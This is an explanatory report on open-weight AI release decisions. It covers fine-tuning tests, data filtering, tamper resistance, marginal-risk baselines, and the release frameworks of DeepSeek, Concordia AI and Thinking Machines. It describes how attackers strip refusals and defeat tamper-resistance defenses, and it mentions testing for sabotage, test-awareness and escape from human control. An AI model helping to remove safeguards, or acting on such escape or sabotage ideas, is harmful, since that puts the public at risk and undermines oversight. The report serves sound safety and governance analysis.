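| The model trained not to refuse | What the model can already do | Skills an attacker could add |
| The model trained for dangerous tasks | Roughly what a well-funded expert could achieve | Results from better data, tools or methods than the testers had |

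The last row still describes a lower bound, though a higher one. Such tests give a tighter upper bound, as Tse and colleagues say they do, only if the testers are at least as good as any future attacker.

### Filtering the training data

The results of a worst-case test would be less alarming if some safeguards still worked after someone modified the model. The most promising way to achieve this is to filter dangerous material out of the training data.

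In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. They trained some on ordinary text and others on text from which they had removed documents related to biological threats. A keyword search flagged about 8 percent of the documents, and for one version a small AI model then reviewed some of these so that harmless ones could stay. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing needed for training.

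The researchers tested the models with harmless questions on related biology. The filtered models did no better than chance when they had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives, but their general abilities were unaffected. The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on about 300 million *tokens* (words or pieces of words) of relevant scientific text over 10,000 *steps*, each a small adjustment of the weights. The filtered models still showed substantial resistance, whereas attackers can usually undo safeguards added after training within several hundred steps.

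Ten thousand steps is not much for a determined attacker, however, since each attack took about 17 hours on two high-end processors. O'Brien and colleagues expect good training data to be harder to obtain than computing power, because the public dataset they used and its accompanying tests cost more than $200,000 to make. The attacker in the gpt-oss study, with at least $1 million for computing alone, might be able to afford that.

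Filtering also can't stop a model from using information that someone gives it. When the researchers supplied the abstract of a relevant paper, the filtered models answered questions about it well. *Circuit breaking*, a separate defense that disrupts a model's internal processing of dangerous material, prevented this. But no combination of defenses withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. O'Brien and colleagues point out that if the information is easy to find, a person could look it up without the model.

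The models were small and were not trained as chatbots, so the results may not apply to the largest systems. The researchers did measure knowledge carefully, though. On the original multiple-choice test, picking the longest answer scored 46 percent, when random guessing should give 25. The researchers therefore dropped every question that three other models could answer from the answer choices alone. Otherwise, a filtered model that was only good at multiple-choice tests might have seemed to know biology.

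### Why halving biology data made no clear difference

OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss seems to contradict this. The company had filtered out hazardous material and cut several biology datasets by about half. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut in this way. After they removed the refusals from both, gpt-oss was no worse at biology than its general ability would predict.

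Both findings can be correct because removing half the documents on a subject is very different from removing all of them. If a fact appears in 40 documents, removing half still leaves about 20 in the training data. O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove every relevant document and accepted the loss of many harmless ones. The models also differed greatly in size. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need more thorough filtering.

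The two comparisons also differed in strength. O'Brien and colleagues trained otherwise identical models on different data, so they could attribute the difference in results to the filter. gpt-oss and o4-mini were separate products, and a difference in how OpenAI trained them could have hidden a modest effect. The gpt-oss result shows only that halving some biology data made no clear difference. Casper and colleagues cite it as a case of ineffective filtering, but it does not show what OpenAI's separate filter for hazardous material achieved.

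How well filtering training data works also depends on the kind of harm. A model learns specialized knowledge from relatively few documents, but O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it can pick up tendencies such as abusive language without any precise knowledge. That would explain why filtering works less well against these tendencies. Filtering is harder still for cybersecurity because defenders and attackers need much the same skills, so a developer that removed everything useful to an attacker could end up with a poor programming assistant.

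### Training models to resist tampering

Other defenses start with a model that already has the dangerous ability. *Tamper-resistant training* aims to make later harmful fine-tuning fail, or to make the model lose its general abilities if the fine-tuning succeeds. *Unlearning* trains a model to forget particular knowledge.

Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, tested six tamper-resistance defenses on four open-weight models. They ran the same harmful fine-tuning at three strengths, 72 runs in total, and kept going to see whether the protection would last. Every run left the model more harmful than it was at release, by an average of 0.372 on a scale from 0 to 1. At the highest strength, all six defended versions of Llama 3.1 finished within 0.013 of the undefended model's harmfulness score.

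Some defenses did better than this suggests. One kept harmfulness low on one model throughout, and in several runs the model became more harmful only as it lost general ability, which would make it less useful to an attacker. Still, the defenses usually only delayed the attacker. The developer must choose a defense before release, while the attacker can study the released weights and then decide how long to train.

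Unlearning has similar weaknesses. Tse and colleagues report that it tends to hide knowledge without removing it, and that researchers have undone leading methods by fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples. Casper and colleagues find that researchers who propose a defense often report that it resists thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, but when others attack these defenses, the best last only several hundred steps. A reviewer should therefore give little weight to a claim of tamper resistance that only the defense's inventors have tested.

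Filtering is the best-supported defense available for biology, and nothing comparable exists for cybersecurity. None of these defenses is strong enough to replace a worst-case test, and at most they may improve its result.

### Open technical problems

Casper and colleagues list 16 unsolved problems in managing the risks of open-weight models, grouped by stage of a model's life.

| Stage | Unsolved problems |
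|---|---|
| Training data | Which harms filtering can prevent; how to filter across languages, images and larger models; how dangerous abilities arise, perhaps even from harmless data |
| Training methods | Unlearning that survives tampering; changing a model's beliefs without side effects; stopping a model from using harmful information it looks up |
| Tampering tests | Standard ways to run them; which modifications to include; which attacks and defenses are most worth testing; how to test thousands of models |
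| Gradual release | Whether outsiders could reconstruct the part of a model that a developer keeps on its servers; how to make such split models fast and cheap enough; whether hardware locks or encryption are practical |
| Tracing models after release | Marks in the weights that survive modification; identifying a model's ancestors among huge numbers of variants; proving how a developer trained a model |

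Researchers who test tampering have concentrated on fine-tuning, although people can also weaken safeguards by merging models, deleting parts of them or compressing them. A developer that tests only fine-tuning may miss an easier attack. Researchers also haven't agreed on a unit for the strength of an attack. One study may report training steps and another tokens or dollars, so a defense that looks strong by one measure may look weak by another.

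Few developers report testing what others could do with their downloadable weights. Casper and colleagues examined the documentation for ten widely downloaded model families from 2025, each from a different organization. Six mentioned selecting training data for safety, but only the gpt-oss documentation described a tampering test, and none mentioned tamper-resistant training. Some developers may have done work they didn't report, but outsiders can't take it into account.

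### What to ask about a worst-case test

Suppose the company behind Alder, the invented coding model, decides to publish its weights. Its scope sheet describes five criminals with $100,000 who attack a hospital. That budget is too low for a worst-case fine-tuning test, because a richer group could modify Alder and publish a version for the criminals to download. An assumed budget of $1 million or more, like OpenAI's, would be more appropriate. A reviewer should also ask whether the testers spent close to that much and had the skills of the attacker they imitated.

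The company then has to choose which domains to test. Cybersecurity is the obvious choice for a coding model, but it shouldn't be the only one. In the gpt-oss results, removing refusals made a large difference in biology and none in cybersecurity, so a result from one field is a poor guide to another. Developers of image models need to look beyond the usual list of catastrophic risks. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

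Testers should give the model any tool a downloader could connect to it. For Alder, that means email and cloud accounts as well as the browser and code execution. OpenAI used fairly simple tools with gpt-oss, although earlier studies had found that software for dividing a task among several agents can improve performance. If the testers leave out a tool that attackers already use, the reviewer should treat the result as an underestimate.

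A reviewer needs the names, versions and dates of the comparison models, and should ask whether they received the same training and tools as the model being assessed. Fine-tuning every comparison model may cost too much, but fine-tuning the strongest one would show how much the difference in training affects the results.

The company should also decide in advance when to stop training. Zloczower and colleagues cite a rule from earlier security research, which is to double the attacker's effort and check that the success rate doesn't rise. For Alder, the company might continue until doubling the training adds less than two points, then publish the intermediate scores. If the scores are still rising when the budget runs out, the company should say so, because an attacker with the weights can keep training past that point.

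## Measuring added risk against a baseline

A worst-case test may show that criminals could turn a model into a useful tool, but publishing the model may change little if they already have another tool that is just as good. Marginal risk is the change from a baseline, whereas *absolute risk* is the total.

Other industries also use marginal risk. GAMAB (from the French for "globally at least as good"), a principle in European transport regulation, requires that a new system be no more dangerous than the best existing ones. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), calls marginal risk a generally sensible measure for AI. Marginal risk is usually easier to estimate than absolute risk. For example, a tester can give two groups the same task, let only one use the model, and compare the results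 without knowing how many people would attempt it.

### Six steps, applied to fake intimate images

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out six steps for judging the marginal risk of an open-weight model. It applies them to two kinds of misuse, one of which is making sexualized images of real people without their consent.

1. *Identify the threat.* The analyst names the misuse, the people who would commit it and their resources. Here they are mostly individuals, or groups on platforms such as Reddit and Telegram, who alter pictures of public figures or people they know.
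2. *Describe the existing risk.* People had long used Photoshop for this, and later face-swapping software. With one Telegram bot, users made more than 100,000 sexualized images of women.
3. *Describe the existing defenses.* Social media platforms can remove the images, and a nonprofit called Stop NCII coordinates removals across platforms. It is much harder to stop people from running the software, which works on ordinary computers.
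4. *Look for evidence of marginal risk.* People can fine-tune an open-weight image model to depict a particular person. Once they share that version, others can use it with far less skill than Photoshop requires. They can also easily get around the model's safeguards.
5. *Judge how easily society could defend against the new risk.* Some of these models run on a phone, so nobody can realistically stop them from spreading. Websites can still remove the images and any models made specifically to produce them.
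6. *State the uncertainties and assumptions.* Even if future models resist this misuse, the old ones will stay in circulation, and offenders can move to small or encrypted platforms.

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open-weight models added considerable risk in this case. They judged the added risk to be low in their other case, the automated search for software flaws. Attackers already had programs that find flaws, defenders could use the same models, and no criminals were known to have succeeded with open-weight ones. Keeping the weights private might also have achieved little, because a provider can't easily tell a criminal's request from a security researcher's.

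The six steps assess the risk of releasing a model, but they do not show how to weigh that risk against the benefits. They also cannot reveal kinds of misuse that nobody has thought of.

### What the evidence lacked

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found that only one completed all of them. Four of the seven, including those on phishing and biological weapons, contained no evidence of marginal risk. The study on biological weapons found that a model could give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, but much of that information was already on the internet. Two studies from early 2024 compared models with the internet, and neither found that a model gave significantly more access to such information. Kapoor and colleagues stress that an incomplete study is not necessarily wrong, but it can't show by itself that open-weight models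 have made the world more dangerous.

Later research has filled some of these gaps. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with rival open-weight models, which provides direct evidence for the fourth step, though from tests rather than attacks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) estimates the existing risk of nine kinds of cyberattack and how much AI adds to it. It also cites cases from 2025 in which AI gave attackers meaningful help, so the 2024 judgment about cybersecurity is out of date.

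In November 2026, Tse and colleagues found that most evaluations of open-weight models still did not systematically compare the models with existing tools. There is also little evidence on the fifth step, because a study of what attackers gain from a model does not show how quickly defenders will adapt.

### How the baseline decides the answer

Suppose a company wants to know how much its new open-weight model would add to the risk of one kind of attack. The table gives invented figures for three situations.

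| Situation | Attempts a year | Success rate | Harmful events a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 100 | 2% | 2.00 |
| Existing open-weight models | 115 | 2.8% | 3.22 |
| The new model is also available | 120 | 3% | 3.60 |

Compared with no AI, the added risk is 1.6 events a year, an increase of 80 percent. Compared with existing open-weight models, it is 0.38 events a year, an increase of about 12 percent. The company could prevent those 0.38 events by withholding the model. The 1.6 events are the combined effect of every model so far, and 1.22 of them would happen whatever the company did. Readers who see only the smaller figure will not learn that AI has nearly doubled the risk.

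The smaller figure is also easier to get wrong. If the success rate with the new model could be anywhere from 2.6 to 3.4 percent, there would be between 3.12 and 4.08 harmful events a year, which is clearly more than the 2 without AI. Compared with existing models, however, the change could range from a decrease of 0.10 to an increase of 0.86, so the company couldn't be sure its model adds any risk. The uncertainty would be smaller if the testers had misjudged the new and existing models in the same way, because some of the error would cancel out. A reviewer should therefore ask for the range as well as the difference.

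### Which baselines developers and researchers use

| Baseline | Who uses it | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|---|
| No AI, or the technology of a fixed year such as 2023 | Researchers who build quantitative risk models | How much AI as a whole has added |
| Web search and other existing tools | Amazon; most trials that compare people with and without a model | Whether the model helps more than what people can already find |
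| The developer's previous model | The UK AI Security Institute, when it tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024 | What the update changed |
| Rivals' models | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, in their 2025 frameworks | What the developer's own restraint would achieve |
| A hosted release of the same model | Kapoor and colleagues, who suggest it for open-weight releases | What publishing the weights adds |

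A reviewer who uses a hosted model as the baseline has to examine how well its safeguards work. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that a hosted release is safe, and the Grok scandal shows why. An open-weight image model would add a lot of risk compared with a well-protected service, but much less compared with Grok in late December 2025.

When an organization wants to replace an existing process with AI, that process is the natural baseline. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to compare the two when nobody knows the right answers, for instance because outcomes take years to appear.

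Rivals' models are the most disputed baseline. As of October 2025, thirteen organizations had published safety frameworks, and Williams, Dreksler and colleagues found that at least six mentioned comparing risk against other companies' models, sometimes only implicitly. Amazon's framework, for example, refers to "existing tools", which may include those models. Anthropic's 2023 policy let the company loosen its restrictions in response to a rival only in an "extreme emergency". From October 2024, the policy said Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the risk would then be small, and promised to press the US government to act on the overall risk.

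In April 2025, OpenAI set stricter conditions for lowering its safeguards. It would have to confirm rigorously that a rival had released such a model without comparable safeguards, judge that lowering its own would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and stay more protective than the rival. Stelling and colleagues quote another passage in which OpenAI includes the risk from other companies' models in what it considers when judging whether its safeguards are sufficient.

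Under Meta's February 2025 framework, a model reached the "critical" threshold only if a catastrophe would not occur without "this particular model". If two models could each make the same attack possible, neither would meet the literal definition.

### How risk builds up across releases

The main criticism of marginal risk is that total risk can keep rising while each increase looks small. Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, separate two kinds of baseline. A pre-AI baseline leaves out modern AI, for example by assuming the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available, so it rises whenever someone releases a more dangerous one. Each model may then seem safe enough even as the combined risk becomes unacceptable. Alaga and Chen found that developers' policies were inconsistent about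 which kind of baseline they used.

Suppose each release raises the risk by 10 percent over the previous one, and every company considers 10 percent acceptable. After eight releases, the risk is 1.1^8, or about 2.14 times the original level. If four companies each release two models a year, the risk doubles in about a year, even though no company approved an increase of more than 10 percent for any release.

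Raman and colleagues, in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, warn that approving each model because it is only slightly riskier than the one before is a slippery slope that could lead to exponential growth in risk. They are especially concerned about open-weight models. A developer can lower the baseline again by withdrawing a dangerous hosted model, but cannot withdraw weights that are already public. Raman and colleagues therefore reject this justification for open-weight releases.

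Williams, Dreksler and colleagues describe a faster version, in which one careless company releases a dangerous model and the others lower their protections to keep up, so the least responsible company sets the standard for everyone. They report that the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, has warned that marginal risk could lead to "risk creep".

### When an equal model is already available

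Defenders of the rival baseline reply that withholding a model adds no safety if an equally capable one is already available. This is a good argument for some kinds of misuse. If a criminal can get the same help by downloading another model, extra safeguards would cost the company money and frustrate honest users without protecting anyone.

Williams, Dreksler and colleagues point out that the argument holds only if criminals know about the other model and can easily switch to it. Otherwise they may keep using a well-known model that refuses their requests, and succeed only when its developer lowers the safeguards. The argument also requires that the two models be no more useful together than separately, which GovAI considers unlikely because models have different strengths.

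Comparing a model's risk with that of products already available fails for harm that grows with the number of users. Suppose a chatbot without certain protections gives dangerous medical advice to one user in 100,000 each year. If a rival with 10 million users drops the protections, about 100 people a year receive such advice. If a company with 40 million users then does the same, about 400 more people receive it each year. The rival's product was already available, but most of those 400 people weren't using it.

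A post on the forum LessWrong, *marginal risk is bs*, compares AI companies with careless virus laboratories. If a laboratory has a 1 percent chance each month of causing a pandemic, its managers can't excuse themselves by pointing to another equally careless laboratory. The comparison is persuasive, but it does not refute marginal risk, because a correct calculation of marginal risk also shows that the second laboratory is dangerous. If the two laboratories' accidents are independent, the chance of at least one pandemic in a given month is 1 − 0.99², or 1.99 percent. The second laboratory adds 0.99 percentage points, almost as much as if the first did not exist. Similarly, another company's AI model reduces the added risk of a release only if people would use that model instead, and it does not reduce a danger that each model creates independently, such as the chance that it might escape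 human control.

A company also has to establish that the rival's model is as capable and less protected. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had not yet determined whether its own model had passed the relevant threshold. It would have even less information about a competitor's model. A company under commercial pressure also has a reason to decide that its rivals are careless. GovAI found that companies do not explain in their frameworks how they would make this judgment.

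The argument may not work in court either. If a worker developed cancer after exposure at several asbestos mines, each mine owner could say that the other mines would have caused the illness anyway. Courts in some jurisdictions would still hold every owner liable.

### Keeping the total in view

One remedy is to keep the baseline constant. If every developer compared its model with the technology of 2023, eight increases of 10 percent would show up as a doubling. This comparison gets harder over time because fewer people work without AI and defenses change. It would also be unfair to blame the latest developer for the whole increase. Alaga and Chen ask developers to state which kind of baseline they use, be more open about what drives the risk, and prepare to reduce the total risk before it becomes unacceptable. In the invented example, the company could report both 1.6 and 0.38.

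Another remedy is an absolute ceiling on risk. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), the EU's code of practice calls for clear, measurable thresholds for acceptable systemic risk. Koessler and colleagues suggest that, instead of triggering an automatic ban, crossing a ceiling could require a company to run further tests or notify a regulator, which might have the power to veto the release.

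A separate ceiling for each model would not limit the total, however, because the number of models can grow. Suppose society accepts at most 4 of the invented attacks a year, and the total is already 3.60. A release that adds 0.38 would bring it to 3.98 and be allowed. A second such release would bring it to 4.36 and be blocked, even if its developer had been as careful as the others. Someone with authority over all the developers would have to decide who may use the remaining allowance. *CENTRY* (2026) proposes a "risk budget" that divides the acceptable risk among the components of a single AI system and updates the estimates while the system is in use. Dividing a budget among competing companies would be much harder.

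Developers can also change the ceilings they set for themselves, which weakens the assurance those ceilings give. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of changes to safety frameworks, reports that one developer changed its response to "high" risk from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". The developer disclosed the change, and its new rule still requires measures that reduce the risk to moderate.

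The third remedy is to review periodically how much harm has occurred. This works best for common harms such as fraud. If rare events happen independently, their number in a year varies by roughly the square root of the yearly average, which is about 1.8 for an average of 3.22. Even if investigators knew the old average exactly, they would need more than 80 years of records to clearly distinguish a rise to 3.60 from chance. They could detect the full rise from 2 to 3.60 in about three years. Investigators can therefore use a review to detect accumulated risk much more easily than to identify which release caused it.

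### Estimating the numbers

Before release, developers have to estimate attempted attacks, success rates and damage because they can't yet measure them. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes how to do this. For a specific scenario, the method multiplies four quantities: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. The first step is to estimate these quantities for a world where AI gives attackers negligible help, using past incidents and expert advice.

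The researchers estimate an attack's chance of success by dividing it into steps and multiplying the steps' probabilities. Suppose a break-in at a hospital takes five steps, each with a 60 percent chance of success once the earlier ones have succeeded. The whole attack then succeeds 7.8 percent of the time. If Alder, the invented coding model, raised each step's chance by ten percentage points, to 70 percent, the attack's chance of success would more than double, to 16.8 percent.

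Experts then estimate how the quantities would change if attackers had AI of a given ability. For example, they might estimate how likely a criminal group is to develop a certain type of malware if its model can solve a particular test problem but nothing harder. Each expert gives a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the true value lies between those two. They discuss their answers and then revise them privately. Finally, a computer repeatedly picks an expert, draws a value for each quantity from that expert's ranges, and multiplies the values to produce a spread of possible annual losses.

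In one check of the method, the researchers secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to a cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three. The result is encouraging, but it comes from only one expert.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. In one, a criminal group breaks into a small business through an application exposed to the internet, steals and encrypts its data, and demands a ransom. The researchers approached 43 experts. Nine took part, and each had to provide about 50 sets of estimates. They estimated that AI would increase the expected losses, but disagreed far more about the number of attackers and the damage than about the chance of success. A minority of very bad outcomes raised the average total loss above the middle half of the simulated outcomes.

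The researchers also had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, simulate five cybersecurity experts. On average, its probability estimates were within 6 percent of the human experts', but its estimates of some other quantities were up to 70 percent lower. When the estimates were multiplied together, the added risk could be more than ten times as high with the human experts' numbers as with the simulated ones. Human experts estimated the effect of AI in only this scenario. For the other eight, the researchers relied on the simulated experts and had one person check the results for implausible values.

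In the models, the best AI of October 2025 raised the risk in seven of the nine scenarios. In the other two, espionage by a state and ransomware attacks on large companies, expected losses fell. The researchers think this was partly an artifact of the method. The simulated experts often gave narrower ranges than those in the baseline, which removed some of the worst outcomes and lowered the average. AI has improved greatly since October 2025, so the researchers' second set of estimates, for AI that can solve every task in the tests they used, is probably a better guide to current systems.

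Murray, Quarks and colleagues advise against using their exact figures to make decisions. A tenfold disagreement would be far larger than a difference like the one between 3.22 and 3.60 events a year, so these risk models can't yet be used to determine whether a release adds a little risk or none. They are more useful for finding the source of a disagreement. If two reviewers agree that an AI model raises an attack's chance of success but disagree on how many new criminals it would attract, they know which number to investigate.

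## Deciding whether and how to release weights

A company deciding whether to publish a model's weights needs more than an estimate of the added risk. It also has to judge what the benefits are worth, whether society could cope with the harm, and whether a more limited release would bring most of the benefits. It can host the model first and publish the weights later, but it can't take back weights it has published.

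### What the decision must weigh

Once the company behind Alder, the invented coding model, has finished its worst-case fine-tuning test, it knows roughly what a skilled team could do with the weights. Tse and colleagues advise developers to set lower capability thresholds for downloadable weights than for a hosted model, because a provider's filters and account bans reduce some of the risk of a hosted model. An ability that the company could accept in a hosted Alder may therefore be too dangerous in a downloadable one.

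The company then asks who could use that ability. The largest models need costly equipment to run and fine-tune, so Tse and colleagues expect misuse of the most advanced open-weight models to come mainly from well-resourced groups. Many more people could use a version of Alder that ran on a laptop.

The severity of the harm would depend partly on how quickly defenders fix their software. An organization that repairs its software within days could use Alder to find its own flaws first, and might end up safer. A hospital that takes six months to install an update would be exposed for most of that time to anyone with a copy of the model.

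The company should compare the added risk of publishing Alder's weights with only the added benefits. Programmers would get much of what they want from a hosted version, so those benefits do not count in favor of publishing.

### The case for open weights

The best argument for open weights is that defenders need models they control. Tse and colleagues point out that security teams can run an open-weight model on their own computers to look for flaws and respond to attacks, without depending on a few providers. A hospital under attack may be unable to send its records to an outside company. It also needs answers to questions that a provider's filter might block because they resemble an attacker's.

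Open weights also let outsiders check what a developer claims about its model. Some research into how models work requires direct access to the weights, and testers who have them can imitate an attacker more realistically. But outsiders with only the weights can't repeat the training, which requires the data and the code.

Thinking Machines argues that the people who do a job know best what AI should do in it, so they should be able to shape their models directly. It warns that without strong open-weight models, expertise could become concentrated in a few laboratories, leaving everyone else less able to understand or govern the technology. DeepSeek argues that openness speeds up research and strengthens society's defenses, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*.

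DeepSeek, Z.AI and Thinking Machines publish weights, so they have a commercial interest in the case for releasing them. Bengio and colleagues, who have no model to sell, also write in the *International AI Safety Report* that the benefits of release may outweigh the added risk.

### The case for holding back

The case for holding back weights starts from the fact that a mistaken release is harder to correct than a mistaken delay. A company that waits three months unnecessarily loses three months of benefits, but one that publishes a dangerous model can't recall it. For this reason, Raman and colleagues reject the argument that a small increase in risk justifies an open-weight release. Yarin Gal and Stephen Casper wrote in the title of a 2025 *Nature* article that AI systems anyone can adapt bring "big opportunities and even bigger risks".

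Once the weights are published, the developer's main remaining protection is the model's safety training, which fine-tuning can remove. Tse and colleagues add that an attacker can get the model itself to write the harmful examples needed for that fine-tuning. Anyone running the model can also omit the hidden watermarks that hosted services add to AI-generated text and images, making fraud and propaganda harder to trace.

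On cybersecurity, Thinking Machines cites Anthropic's April 2026 report that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown flaws across every major operating system and browser, and had written working attacks without human guidance. If anyone could download such a model, defenders would have to repair flaws across a huge number of systems, while an attacker would need only one unrepaired flaw. Thinking Machines is unsure whether attackers or defenders would gain more overall, but concludes that publishing weights indiscriminately is not safe.

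Supporters of openness can reply that a delay protects nobody if attackers already have an equally capable model. They can also object that early access tends to go to large, well-connected organizations, so a small hospital may get access no sooner than attackers do.

Whether and when to release weights depends heavily on the model. Withholding them achieves little if the model is well behind existing open-weight models in every dangerous field. But if it finds software flaws better than anything else available, releasing the weights immediately is hard to defend, because the developer could give security teams a head start through hosted access.

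### DeepSeek's separate approvals

On December 3, 2026, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its risk policy in its website's transparency center. The document was gone by the next day, according to 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), a Chinese news report that drew on copies users had saved. The report gave no reason for the removal, so it is unclear whether DeepSeek still stands by the text.

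The policy requires one approval for offering a model on DeepSeek's servers and a separate one for publishing its weights. The reviews for both approvals cover the same four areas of risk, including cyberattacks and loss of control.

*DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛* (赵, 2026) sets out three questions that the testers answer in order for each area: what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the safeguards available in that form of release reduce the risk enough. The second question matters because, as Liu explains, a model that can deceive people may not tend to do so. The absence of such a tendency is less reassuring for downloadable weights, since someone else can change the model's tendencies by fine-tuning.

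DeepSeek then compares the model with the strongest downloadable model and the leading closed models. It places the model in one of three tiers for each area separately, so a poor average score can't hide an exceptional ability to carry out cyberattacks.

| Tier | The model's ability in the area | What DeepSeek requires before publishing weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The standard safety assessment |
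| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | A red-line analysis, strict safeguards, a test without server-side protections, consideration of a staged release, and approval by the ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the leading closed models | A red-line analysis showing a documented safety margin, and approval by the ethics committee |

A *red line* is an outcome the developer treats as unacceptable. DeepSeek takes its red lines from the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework 2.0*, by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. According to 观察者网, there are five, and the analysis considers where people will use the model, who or what could cause the harm, and which of the model's abilities would make it possible.

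For each danger, the company also records its severity, its likelihood, the uncertainty and its sources, how much the release adds to the risk, and how much it contributes to the accumulated total. This list is from the most detailed of the news reports, *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026). L2 models should preferably have safeguards that keep working after release. If the remaining risk is still unacceptable, DeepSeek can pause the release, choose another version or remove the dangerous ability. Alibaba and Tencent recently announced that they will take a similar step by reducing their advanced models' ability to carry out cyberattacks.

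Because the limit for L1 rises whenever a rival publishes a more dangerous model, DeepSeek could reclassify its own model as L1 without making it safer. The record of accumulated risk could reveal this problem, but the news reports don't describe any total that would stop an L1 release.

The L3 rule is strict in principle, but outsiders could not easily check it. ChinaTechNews notes that DeepSeek relies on expert judgment instead of numerical limits and does not promise to publish its full analysis of the safety margin for its most capable models. Two reviewers could therefore disagree about whether a margin is sufficient and have no agreed way to settle it. In the policy, DeepSeek does promise to summarize the test results and give its reasons for release in each model card.

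DeepSeek keeps its safety testing teams separate from the teams that manage releases. Its ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from management and from the security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and can invite outside experts. The people deciding whether to delay a product therefore include some of those responsible for it. Liu doubts whether such voluntary promises will hold when they conflict with commercial interests.

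### Four dimensions and three zones

The framework by Concordia AI and Z.AI gives more weight to the world outside the company. Tse and colleagues ask developers to judge four dimensions together:

- *Deployment environment* is where and how people will use the model, including any oversight there.
- *Threat source* is the person, fault or accident that could cause harm.
- *Enabling capability* is what the model can do once a skilled group has modified it.
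- *Societal resilience* is how well a society can withstand the harm and recover.

The first three dimensions determine how much danger a release creates, and the fourth determines how much danger society can absorb. A release crosses the threshold when it creates more danger than society can absorb. The same model could therefore be too dangerous this year but acceptable next year if hospitals replace their old software.

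The assessment places the model in one of three zones. In the green zone, the remaining risk is broadly acceptable even for modified versions of the model, and the developer can publish the weights with ordinary documentation and monitoring. In the yellow zone, the risk is tolerable only with further measures, so the developer restricts access or widens it in stages. In the red zone, the developer suspends the release and evaluates the model again. A developer can move a model to a safer zone by reducing the risk and repeating the assessment.

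Societal resilience is the most useful addition, because without it the other procedures could treat a well-defended target and a neglected one alike. It is also very difficult to apply to downloadable weights, because Tse and colleagues refer to the resilience of "the receiving society", but weights published in one country reach every country. If banks in rich countries can cope with Alder and rural clinics elsewhere can't, the company has to decide whose resilience counts. A cautious reviewer would start with the least prepared places where an attack could do serious harm.

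The framework also has no formula for combining the dimensions. Developers have to make an overall judgment, so two careful developers could put the same model in different zones, though they can at least identify which dimension they disagree about.

### The Inkling release

Thinking Machines describes its approach in an account dated July 31, 2026, after releasing Inkling and a smaller version, Inkling-Small. The company considers whether the model is safe and whether the world is ready for it. At each step, it aims to choose the most open form of release that the evidence supports.

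Inkling was not among the most capable models, so the decision mainly concerned whether releasing it would add material risk beyond that from existing open-weight models. A model that is no more capable than those can still make an existing danger worse if its harmful abilities are easier to use. The company also considered whether this was true of Inkling, which handles images and audio as well as text and is easy to customize.

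The company's own tests covered ordinary misuse, dangerous fields such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, and harmful requests made in text, images or audio across 17 languages. The last set of tests paired each harmful request with a harmless one that looked similar, which can reveal whether a model refuses too much or too little.

Four outside organizations tested Inkling before release. Scale AI looked for general misuse, and Handshake AI examined how the model treated vulnerable users, including people at risk of suicide. FAR.AI tried to bring out dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Apollo Research tested for loss of control, including sabotage and awareness of being tested. Thinking Machines concluded from these tests and the fine-tuning study that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk.

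The range of testing was good, but Inkling was a fairly easy case. Because it did not exceed existing open-weight models, the company never had to decide whether defenders were ready for something new. The company suggests ways to prepare them, such as early access, but doesn't say how to judge when they are ready. Its account also explains a decision already made, whereas the other two procedures set rules for future decisions.

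### Where the three procedures disagree

| | DeepSeek | Concordia AI and Z.AI | Thinking Machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main comparison | The strongest open-weight and closed models | The danger from modified versions against society's ability to cope | Existing open-weight models, then the readiness of defenders |
| Result | L1, L2 or L3 in each area | Green, yellow or red zone | The most open option the evidence supports |
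| Loss of control | One of four areas assessed | Left out of risk identification, but included in the red lines | Tested by Apollo Research |

Suppose Alder is better at cyberattacks than any downloadable model but worse than the leading closed ones. DeepSeek's policy would put it in L2 for cyberattacks. Under the Concordia AI and Z.AI framework, it would probably fall in the yellow zone, because many hospitals are slow to patch their software. Thinking Machines' reasoning about Inkling would not apply, because Alder would add to what downloadable models can already do. All three procedures would lead the company to consider a staged release.

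The two approaches could give different results for a model slightly weaker than Alder that came out a month later. With Alder already public, DeepSeek could classify the later model as L1 and publish it after a standard assessment. Under the Concordia AI and Z.AI framework, it could still fall in the red zone if a modified version would cross a red line, regardless of which other models people could download.

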